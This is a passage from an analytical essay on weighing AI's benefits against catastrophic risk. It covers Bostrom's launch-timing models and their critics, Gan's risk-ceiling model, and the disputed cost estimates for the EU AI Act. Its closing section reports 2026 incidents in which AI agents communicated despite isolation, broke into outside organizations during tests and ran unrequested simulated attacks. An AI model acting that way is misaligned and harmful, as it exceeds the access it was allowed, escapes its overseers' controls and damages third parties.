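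The medical benefit is as speculative as the hazard, since Jones simply assumes that AI would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. He also bases his limits on a comparison between adopting AI now and never adopting it, though he acknowledges that waiting until safety research has lowered the risk may be better. As in his model of safety spending, he treats extinction as no worse than the sum of the individual deaths.

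### The 97% cut-off

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves income aside and counts the life-years of people who are alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. A superintelligence might cure aging and keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, around 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when

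(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and points out that 170,000 people die every day.

The cut-off is so high because the remaining life assumed with superintelligence is 35 times as long as without it. If people had 60 years left instead of 40, the cut-off would be 33%. It also falls if people care less about distant years. With a 3% discount rate, Bostrom's formulas make a remaining life worth about 18 years today without superintelligence and 33 years with it, which lowers the cut-off to 44%. A milder adjustment, which values each extra year of life somewhat less than the one before, has little effect. The cut-off is still 93% with the curvature he takes from health economics.

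### Waiting for a safer launch

Few people propose giving up superintelligence forever, so the more useful comparison is between launching it now and launching it later. In Bostrom's next model, safety research steadily lowers the chance p that a launch kills everyone. Let r be the yearly rate at which p falls, m₀ the ordinary death rate and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

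p × r > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

The left side is how much safer the launch becomes in a year. The right side is the chance of dying from something else during that year and so missing a launch that would have succeeded, minus a small credit for the time lived while waiting. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%. His formula then gives these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% |
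|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | none | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.7 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Very slow safety research makes waiting pointless, and very fast research soon finishes the job. The longest waits come in between.

The death rate in this model exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait. At 2.5% a year, about 200 million people now alive would die in the next twelve months. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. A constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average lifespan, but most people alive today are too young to be likely to die soon. With a death rate of 0.8% and launch risk falling by 10% a year, people should wait until the risk is about 6%, not 19%. If the risk starts at 20%,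 the wait is about a decade instead of eight months.

Bostrom also expects the pace of safety research to change over time. Until someone builds a system capable of superintelligence, researchers have to work on weaker ones. Once such a system exists, they can study it directly and use it in their research, so he assumes weeks or months of rapid progress, then a slower year, and eventually very little progress. In most of the cases he tries, the best plan is to pause for a few months to a few years between building the system and releasing it generally. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some cases, it is worth speeding up the earlier work to reach the productive period sooner.

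With testing, the length of the pause depends on what researchers find. In Bostrom's example, the initial chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, safety work has lowered the average estimate from 50% to 40%. A pass would lower it to 24%, and a failure would raise it to 64%. Fixing the launch date in advance would mean ignoring the test results.

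The burst of progress is a reasonable guess, but nobody has observed it. A late pause also requires companies to stop when the commercial rewards are greatest. Bostrom thinks it would work best if a leading company used part of its lead to pause, because the pause would end by itself once a rival caught up. He notes, though, that current leads are only a few months. He also warns that a premature pause could discredit later calls for caution, that an exemption for national security could move the work into military projects, and that computing power built up during a pause could make progress more abrupt afterwards.

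### Why a higher discount rate can favor delay

In climate policy, people pay for precaution now and benefit later, so a higher discount rate weakens the case for precaution. With superintelligence, the danger comes at launch, while most of the reward is centuries of extra life. A higher discount rate therefore shrinks the reward more than the danger, which makes it worth waiting longer for a safer launch.

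This changes if a successful launch also makes life much better straight away. An impatient person then dislikes waiting for the improvement. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formulas give these waits:

| Quality of life after a successful launch | No discounting | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
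| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |

The effect of discounting changes sign when life becomes about 1.2 times as good as it is today. If safety improves by only 1% a year, life would have to become 3.4 times as good before the sign changes.

Jones finds another reversal when he gives the future more weight. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, a much lower discount rate reduces the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% (with η at 2), because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%, since all later generations would live longer too. Someone who cares more about the future therefore doesn't always have a reason to reject the gamble. They still have a strong reason to make AI safer first, but Jones leaves out that option by considering only a choice between now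 and never.

### What the critics say

Bostrom's paper drew strong criticism, partly because it counts only existing people, although he had spent years arguing for the importance of future generations in *Astronomical Waste* and elsewhere. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls Bostrom's conclusion reckless and fears that policymakers will use it as a guide.

Counting future people affects how long to wait before launching AI far more than it affects the choice between launching now and never launching. Suppose that people not yet born would each live 1,400 years if humanity survives the launch, and would lose nothing from a delay. Including them barely changes the 97% cut-off, because they would gain long lives too. But if the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9 years if only existing people count, 17 years if future people are as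 numerous as present ones, and 67 years if they are a hundred times as numerous.

Bostrom has replied that he doesn't regard this narrow view as the whole of ethics, but thinks it might be part of a more plausible view. He has also argued that governments spend much more on current citizens than on the distant future. They do, and cost-benefit analysis usually works this way too, but spending less on future people is different from giving no weight to whether they exist.

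Haggstrom's objection about consent is harder to answer. A patient who chooses risky surgery risks only their own life, whereas a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's. He accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, but wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. The paper does not discuss consent, but it says that the best launch date is earlier for old, sick and poor people than for young and comfortable ones, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the wait. These differences in people's interests strengthen the case for asking them.

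People also want things other than more years for themselves. Haggstrom thinks an ordinary person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Many people want their children to outlive them and human life to continue. Bostrom concludes that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents would wait for the sake of the young and the young would hurry for the sake of their grandparents, but his argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

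The assumed life extension is also questionable. If only a tenth of people received the treatment, average life expectancy after a launch would be 176 years and the cut-off would fall to 77%. Bostrom calls the assumed 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, but he has no evidence that such treatments are possible or that everyone would get them. He agrees that if ordinary medicine slowed aging first, people could reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence. His calculation also treats death as the worst outcome, though a powerful AI could leave people alive in misery.

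Bostrom notes that x can stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of humanity would then satisfy the same inequality if the remaining 3% lived for 1,400 years each, because the average would be 42 years (0.03 × 1,400). Hardly anyone would accept such a launch, so average life expectancy is not a sufficient test.

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom finds this too convenient, because an author can disown a conclusion that others will use. The timing models are still useful, since they apply to any estimate of safety progress. The 97% cut-off deserves much less weight, because it depends on an invented benefit and on excluding everyone who might live later.

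### A ceiling on danger and a limit on delay

In the preprint *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a government could limit both the danger from AI and the delay. The model draws on proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan describes proposals for a temporary pause, for reserving at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, and for requiring companies to use older models for their own AI research. Another option is a monthly ceiling on existential risk, for example 1% per company, with outside assessors measuring the risk.

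Gan models the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The government promises that the monthly hazard will never exceed 4.9%, or about 1.6% for each of three companies, and that no advance will arrive more than 12 months late.

Without safety research, the final system's hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so research must halve it 5.8 times. If companies devoted all their computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so they would need at least 17 months. They have 30 months, the usual 18 plus 12 of delay. Since 17 is 57% of 30, the two promises cannot both be kept under any government rule if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

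One way to keep both promises is to spend a year on safety research and then follow the normal development path. If computing power quadruples during that year, as assumed, development that would have taken half of a company's computing power takes only an eighth, and the rest can go to safety. The plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed under the main assumptions. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two years.

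If the government can be sure that safety research is as productive as assumed, it is enough for companies to do 7.5 months of it first. Customers then lose less, only 4.1% of the five-year value, and the chance of catastrophe is again about 8%.

Many of the inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, including the 18 months, the 75% risk at full speed, the number of companies, the year of acceptable delay, and the estimate that strict outside assessment could lower the risk to 40%. Gan treats that assessment as equivalent to a 12-month pause and calculates from this that each month of normal safety research cuts all later hazard by 8.3%. The final risk is therefore low largely because safety research is assumed to work well, so the result isn't independent evidence that it does.

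The monthly ceiling also allows a higher total risk than it seems to. A hazard of 4.9% a month for 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe, so an official who wants to limit the total risk should cap it directly. The plan's total risk is much lower than 77% because the hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

Gan also tests whether a later pause would be better, as Bostrom suggests. In a version without the monthly ceiling, a 12-month pause lowers the risk most if it starts immediately, leaving about 15%. Waiting helps noticeably only if safety research triples in productivity as AI improves and half of what researchers learn early becomes obsolete. In that case, the best pause starts after nine months and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. An early pause is therefore reasonable even if one expects later research to be more productive.

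### Growing quickly through a dangerous period

The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose work Gan draws on, distinguish risk that accumulates over time from risk that comes with each technical advance. A dangerous system can cause a disaster in any month it is in use. Training a more capable system adds a separate risk, no matter how long people wait before doing it.

Suppose humanity will spend 20 years with dangerous technology before it develops reliable defenses. Each year carries a hazard of 1%, and the advances needed to reach safety carry a total hazard of 5%. The combined hazard is 25%, which gives a 22% chance of catastrophe. If progress were twice as fast, the dangerous period would last 10 years and the chance would fall to 14%, whereas slower progress would lengthen the period and raise the chance.

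Aschenbrenner had earlier described a "time of perils", in which people are advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy civilization but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Bostrom summarises the resulting argument that faster growth can shorten this period and raise the chance of long-run survival, even if it increases the danger for a while.

Gan's model gives the argument some support. If safety research achieves nothing, requiring companies to reserve computing power for safety and customers lengthens the dangerous period from 18 to 30 months and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A pause can still lower the risk in that case, but only if it starts early, while existing systems are fairly safe, and companies move faster through the dangerous stages afterwards.

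The case for speed is weaker if faster progress makes each advance more dangerous, for example because companies have less time to test. If moving twice as fast also doubled the 5% hazard from the advances, the chance of catastrophe would be 18%. At four times the speed and four times that hazard, it would be back to 22%. Speed also helps only if the danger ends. In Gan's main scenario, it ends once AI surpasses the best experts, but a government would gain nothing by rushing toward a technology that was still more dangerous.

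### An extra year or two

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing the growth of AI's capabilities could provide an extra year or two. According to Gan, he wants to use that time to test systems, study how they work inside and make them pursue the goals their developers intend. Haggstrom writes that Amodei had insisted on pushing ahead in an earlier essay.

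The main objection is that delay costs lives. Bostrom's model is a good test of Amodei's proposal, because it gives that cost as much weight as any of these models does. If a successful launch would let people live for 1,400 more years, a two-year delay breaks even when the chance of catastrophe falls this far:

| Risk of launching now | With 2.5% of people dying each year | With 0.8% dying each year |
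|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 16.0% | 18.9% |
| 50% | 47.6% | 49.3% |

The right-hand column is closer to the number of people who die each year. Someone who accepts the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers should therefore favor the delay if it would remove a little over a quarter of the risk. Gan's much higher estimate easily justifies the delay. But if the risk is below about 1.4%, even eliminating it would not make up for two years of ordinary deaths. A superforecaster who held the group's median estimate of 0.38% and accepted the 1,400-year figure should therefore oppose the delay.

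Most people who expect less from AI medicine should be more willing to accept delay. If AI would prevent only one death in twenty, a two-year delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths, or less than 0.1% of the world's population. Lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more lives in expectation. The argument that delay causes deaths is strong only for someone confident both that AI would soon cure aging and that it is already fairly safe.

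These calculations assume that the extra time goes to useful safety research and that a less careful developer doesn't take the lead in the meantime. If either assumption is wrong, people lose two years of AI's benefits and face much the same danger, as in Tan's model of a race between rivals.

The verdicts depend on different inputs:

| Choice | Verdict | Input that decides it | Verdict if it changes |
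|---|---|---|---|
| Run AI for faster growth alone | Accept a 4% chance of extinction | Curvature of utility (2) and yearly hazard (1%) | 33% if η is 1; stop at once if the hazard is 2% |
| Adopt AI that also halves the death rate | Accept up to 29% | The fall in the death rate | 4.9% without it |
| Launch superintelligence now or never | Accept up to 97% | 1,400-year lives, with all years counting equally | 33% if people gain only 20 years; 44% with a 3% discount rate |
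| Launch now or later, starting from a 50% risk | Wait 9 years | Safety progress (10% a year) and who counts | No wait if progress is 1% a year; 67 years if future people count a hundredfold |
| Promise both a risk ceiling and at most a year's delay | Possible, with an 8% risk | Productivity of safety research | Impossible below 57% of the assumed productivity |
| Speed up through a dangerous period | Safer | Whether danger builds up with time | More dangerous if speed makes each advance much riskier |
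| Delay by two years, starting from a 5% risk | Worthwhile if the risk falls below 3.6% | How much risk the extra time removes | Never worthwhile if the risk starts below 1.4% |

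## Assessing actual AI rules

Governments writing AI rules have estimated compliance costs in some detail but have hardly tried to value the harm the rules would prevent. The fullest official attempt is the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied its proposal for the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law.

### Five options for the AI Act

The Commission's baseline was a Europe without a specific law on AI, but with the planned revisions to the rules on machinery and product safety. It expected that violations of people's rights could grow as AI spread, and that member states would pass conflicting laws. It compared five alternatives with this baseline. The costs are estimated maximums for 2025.

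| Option | Compliance cost | Cost of checking compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary label for trustworthy AI | €0 to €3bn | €0 |
| 2. Separate rules for particular sectors | No estimate | No estimate |
| 3. Mandatory rules for high-risk AI | €100m to €500m | About €100m |
| 3+. The same, with voluntary codes for other AI | €100m to €500m, or up to €3bn with the voluntary part | Slightly above €100m |
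| 4. Mandatory rules for all AI | About €3bn | €1bn to €3bn |

The Commission chose option 3+. "High-risk" covers uses such as selecting job applicants, grading students and controlling critical infrastructure.

The cost figures come mainly from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Commission had ordered. They estimated how many hours each new duty would take and multiplied the hours by a standard wage. For an average AI system, which they assumed costs €170,000 to develop, the results were:

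| Requirement | Cost per system |
|---|---|
| Data quality | €2,763 |
| Documentation | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |

The Commission counted only the first three rows, which add up to about €10,800. It assumed that companies would do about a third of this work anyway, which left €6,000 to €7,000, or roughly 4% of the development cost. It applied that percentage to €65 billion of investment, the highest forecast for 2025, and got about €3 billion for all AI. It then assumed that 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk, which reduced the estimate to between €100 million and €500 million.

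It left out the fourth row because a company has to make its product work whether or not a law requires it. It left out the fifth because the organization using the system, not the one selling it, pays for human oversight. That is a reason to list the cost separately, but society still bears it. If a tenth of the €65 billion went into high-risk systems, there would be about 38,000 new ones in 2025. If each had one user, and oversight cost the €5,000 to €8,000 a year that the Commission estimates, users would pay another €190 million to €310 million a year.

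The Commission did not make its own estimate of the value of any option's benefits. In a footnote, it cited an outside estimate that a common EU framework on ethics, rather than separate national ones, could add €294.9 billion to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. It compared the options by scoring each with plus signs, from one for "partially better than baseline" to three for "much better". A summary table attached to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) lists fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights as "Not quantifiable". It lists higher trust and legal certainty as "Not directly quantifiable", which means that someone could calculate them with far more data or many assumptions.

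The Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's assessments, rejected the first draft. It approved the second in March 2021, but still found that the Commission had not clearly justified its cost levels or given their sources.

The lack of a value for each option's benefits matters most in the choice between options 3+ and 4. The Commission accepted that option 4, which would regulate all AI, would protect people best, but rejected it as disproportionate because the extra cost would bring little or no extra benefit. That is plausible, since much industrial software poses little danger, but the Commission rated benefits with plus signs, which don't show how large the extra benefit would be.

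The Commission could have done a break-even calculation. Its highest cost estimate for option 3, including the checks, is €600 million a year. If preventing a death is worth €5 million, the rules would break even by preventing 120 deaths a year. They would also break even if they saved 100,000 people a year from losing €6,000 each, for example because a faulty system wrongly refused them a job or loan. Readers could then have judged whether either outcome was likely.

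These are everyday harms, and the 2021 figures are of little use for estimating catastrophic ones. Legislators added the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models during negotiations on the Commission's proposal, after the release of ChatGPT had drawn attention to such models. The assessment therefore covers neither the cost nor the benefit of those duties.

### The €31 billion estimate

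In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of the American think tank ITIF, published a far higher total in Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. Mueller also estimated that the yearly cost would be €10.9 billion by 2025 and that a small company would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product.

The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), which had led the supporting study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had misused its numbers. All five requirements together cost about €29,300, or 17% of the price of an average system. CEPS suspected that he had applied this 17% to all European investment in AI. The arithmetic supports this, since the higher of the two investment forecasts in the Commission's assessment totals €182 billion for 2021 to 2025, and 17% of that is €31 billion.

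CEPS pointed out that the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which it assumed to be 10% of the total, and that few companies would start from nothing. The effect of each correction is easy to work out:

| Share of AI investment that the rules cover | Cost at 17% | Cost at 4.5% |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | €31bn | €8.2bn |
| 35% | €10.8bn | €2.9bn |
| 10% | €3.1bn | €0.8bn |

Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10% was arbitrary, that sectors making up 35% of the European economy were exposed, and that regulators could lengthen the list of high-risk uses. The Commission answered that the law covers particular uses within those sectors, not whole sectors. In education, for example, it covers software that grades students or decides who gets a place. But even applying Mueller's 35% would reduce his total to about a third, so the €31 billion is too high on his assumptions as well as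 on CEPS's.

Mueller's argument about quality management systems, the procedures a company uses to check its own work, was stronger. CEPS had estimated that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it another €71,400 a year. In *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), a WIRED article excerpted on ITIF's website, Commission staff said that counting this cost would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already have such procedures. In *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* (2021), Haataja and Bryson confirm that the Commission dropped some of the supporting study's cost categories, and add that Mueller failed to treat the study and the Commission's document as separate sources.

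If even one in twenty of the 38,000 high-risk systems came from a company that had to set up a quality management system from scratch, those companies would spend a total of €370 million to €630 million, about as much as the Commission's whole estimate. A start-up with one product could spend more on the new procedures than on the product itself.

Mueller also asked why Europe needed the law if companies already did most of what it required. The Commission replied that it could not leave safety and fundamental rights to the goodwill of companies. Both have a point, but the Commission has to use the same baseline for costs and benefits. If the extra cost is small because careful companies already comply, most of the benefit must come from careless ones, whose costs will be well above average.

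### The savings from the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying its digital laws, and claimed in *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) that the measures could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers rules on data and cybersecurity as well as AI, so it doesn't show what the AI Act alone was costing. Digital "business wallets" for official documents would save a further €150 billion a year, but this assumes that every company in the EU adopts one. If a fifth of companies do, and savings are proportional to use, the figure drops to €30 billion.

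The AI part of the EU's Digital Omnibus became law in July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 and 12 months, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2021 cost estimate therefore covers a year in which those duties did not yet apply.

*A Digital Omnibus*, Skiotytė's study for the European Parliament, separates cuts in paperwork from changes to the safeguards themselves. If two laws require the same report and a company now files it once, the saving is a pure gain. Postponing a safeguard also saves money, but somebody goes without the protection. On the Commission's 2021 figures, a year's delay would save companies and their auditors €200 million to €600 million. It would also forgo a year of the benefits that the Commission had called "Not quantifiable", so an official who counted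 only the saving would recommend postponing the rules every year.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California requires its agencies to estimate the economic effects of any major regulation. In 2024 its privacy agency did so for a package of rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions, such as software that screens job applicants. It expected the package to cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. Unlike the Commission, it also put a dollar value on benefits, which it expected to grow from $1.5 billion in the first year to about $66 billion in the tenth.

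However, those benefits came from preventing cybercrime. The agency gave no dollar value for fairer decisions about jobs or loans, so the total is little help in judging whether the rules on automated decisions were worthwhile. The benefit also has to grow by more than 50% a year for nine years to reach $66 billion. Business groups argued that the agency had overstated the benefits and understated the costs.

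In May 2025 the agency narrowed the rules. CalMatters, a Californian news outlet, reported that the estimated first-year cost of the part on automated decisions fell from $834 million to $143 million, and that 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. Privacy and labor groups objected that the agency had given in to industry. The estimate fell mostly because the rules covered less, rather than because the agency had corrected its estimate for the original version. The difference between the two figures reflects savings for businesses, but not how many applicants and borrowers lost protection.

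### No price on a catastrophe avoided

The American laws that most directly address catastrophic risk are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which apply to developers of the most advanced models. No official estimate for any of them appears to include a figure for the catastrophe the law might prevent.

One reason is that California's requirement for an economic assessment applies to regulations that agencies write, and these are laws passed by legislatures. Legislators usually get a fiscal note, which estimates what a bill will cost the state budget. The note might include the salaries of officials who read incident reports, but it leaves out developers' costs and effects on public safety.

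SB 53 defines the harm it covers as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A legislator could therefore have asked for a break-even analysis.

### Why nobody costs inaction

Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, argues that the main obstacle in the United States is institutional, not mathematical. Agencies decide which rules to propose and analyze them. The White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews those analyses, so it has nothing to review when an agency proposes no rule.

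Suppose an agency has enough staff to write only one rule. A labeling rule would bring net benefits of $100 million, and a rule on dangerous laboratory research would bring $100 billion. If the agency chooses the labeling rule, OIRA will confirm that it passes the cost-benefit test, and nobody will calculate the loss from not writing the research rule.

The courts add to this bias. American law requires agencies to collect evidence, invite comments and give reasons when they make a rule, and companies can sue over any of these steps. People can also sue an agency for unreasonable delay, but Livermore describes that right as "nearly a dead letter".

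Some economists have defended this arrangement by arguing that agencies are overactive. William Niskanen argued that agency heads seek ever larger budgets and powers. If agencies propose every rule they can, a review that only stops bad rules will leave all the good ones. Livermore finds this too simple because officials do not earn more when their agency grows, new rules bring lawsuits and hostile hearings, and some appointees want to shrink the agency they run.

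He expects inaction to be worst on catastrophic risks. In 2022 no American agency had clear responsibility for advanced AI, so no agency was failing in its duty by ignoring it. Most of the people at risk cannot vote in American elections because they live abroad or have not been born. The chance of a disaster in any one year may also be too small to interest a politician, although a one-in-a-million yearly chance adds up to about 5% over 50,000 years.

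Livermore's remedy is a regular review in which OIRA looks for precautions that would pass a cost-benefit test and asks agencies or Congress to adopt them. OIRA did something similar under President George W. Bush, when it sent agencies a dozen "prompt letters" suggesting action, one of which helped bring about labels for trans fats in food. Under President Obama, agencies also reviewed their existing rules and found several hundred changes worth making. Livermore concedes that OIRA is short of staff and that such requests may take officials away from better projects. The Commission's procedure has some of the bias his review is meant to correct, since the Commission assesses inaction only as the baseline for something it already wants to propose.

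### Innovation that never happens

Opponents of regulation similarly object that the medicines and companies a rule prevents are as invisible as the disasters it prevents. ITIF (2021) left deterred investment, slower adoption of digital technology and the emigration of entrepreneurs out of its €31 billion estimate of the AI Act's cost because it could not quantify them. A report published by the UK government criticises the CEPS study for calculating compliance costs without assessing whether companies would pass them on to consumers, how prohibitions would affect the market, or whether public trust would change.

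Mueller claimed that the AI Act would cut European investment in AI by almost 20%. Tech Monitor reported the cut as €10.9 billion, which is also his figure for yearly compliance costs. He seems to have assumed that each euro spent on compliance means one less euro invested in AI, rather than measured how companies respond to rules.

Better evidence exists for an earlier European law, the General Data Protection Regulation. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that launches of new apps fell by about half. Estimates of compliance hours would not have revealed this serious loss. The finding may not carry over to frontier AI, because a legal cost high enough to stop someone from building a free app is trivial for a company that spends billions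 on computing.

The Commission instead expects rules to increase trust and therefore demand. Its best example is that hospitals were slow to use AI to diagnose COVID-19 from scans because nobody had certified the software. It also cites a study of a financial "sandbox", in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Companies that entered raised 15% more capital over the next two years. Mueller sees no evidence that a lack of trust is holding European AI back, and the hospital example alone does not prove it.

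Economists can measure some lost innovation by comparing countries or periods with different rules. They cannot do this for an existential catastrophe, because none has happened. Officials who accept only measured effects will therefore tend to count the cost of precaution more fully than its benefit, even if the benefit is larger.

### What the events of 2026 add

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (August 2026) reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found about 1,200 agents exchanging messages when they should have been isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, according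 to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

These incidents count toward the cost of inaction. They show that AI agents can get past their developers' controls and harm outsiders, a claim previously supported mostly by argument and laboratory tests. An analyst can now treat the losses from such break-ins as having begun. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested simulated attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so 29.2% is not the rate to expect in ordinary use.

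None of this evidence establishes the probability of a catastrophe, because nobody knows how often a system that can break into a company could go on to kill millions of people. Suppose such incidents are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Someone who initially put the probability of catastrophe at 5% should then raise it to about 9.5%, and someone who put it at 0.12% should raise it to about 0.24%. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of about 40.

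OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In September it paused training again and shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A leading company evidently thought a short pause was worth what it would lose, which weakens the claim that any pause would be ruinous.

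But OpenAI kept selling its existing models, so the pauses provide little evidence of what a halt lasting years would cost. They also do not show what customers lost by waiting or whether the extra time made the systems safer. They do change the baseline for judging a law, because if companies would pause after an incident anyway, requiring them to do so adds less cost and less benefit than it seems to. Such a law would mainly affect companies that did not want to stop, or pauses before an incident, and the events of 2026 provide no example of either.

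### A checklist for reading an assessment

Suppose a government wants ten AI developers to spend $50 million a year each on outside safety tests. Its assessment reports a cost of $500 million a year and benefits that it could not quantify. A reader can check six things:

1. **Baseline.** What would happen without the rule? If six of the developers already pay for such tests, the rule costs $200 million, and only the added safety at the other four counts as a benefit.
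2. **Scale.** Which number multiplies which? A critic who applied the $50 million to 200 AI companies would get $10 billion, although the rule covers ten.
3. **Unquantified effects.** Does the conclusion treat them as zero? This applies to products delayed as well as to deaths prevented.
4. **Who pays.** Suppose the tests also delay new products, and customers lose $300 million a year by waiting. The total is then $500 million again, but for a different reason, and customers pay most of it.
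5. **Horizon.** Do the costs and benefits cover the same years? Over a decade, the rule costs $5 billion before discounting, so the reader should compare it with the risk over that decade.
6. **Break-even probability.** How much safety would justify the cost? A disaster that killed a million people would be a loss of $10 trillion at $10 million per life, so the rule has to lower its chance by 0.05 percentage points over the decade. If the total chance is 1% and the four untested developers account for a tenth of it, the tests would have to remove half of the danger those four create.
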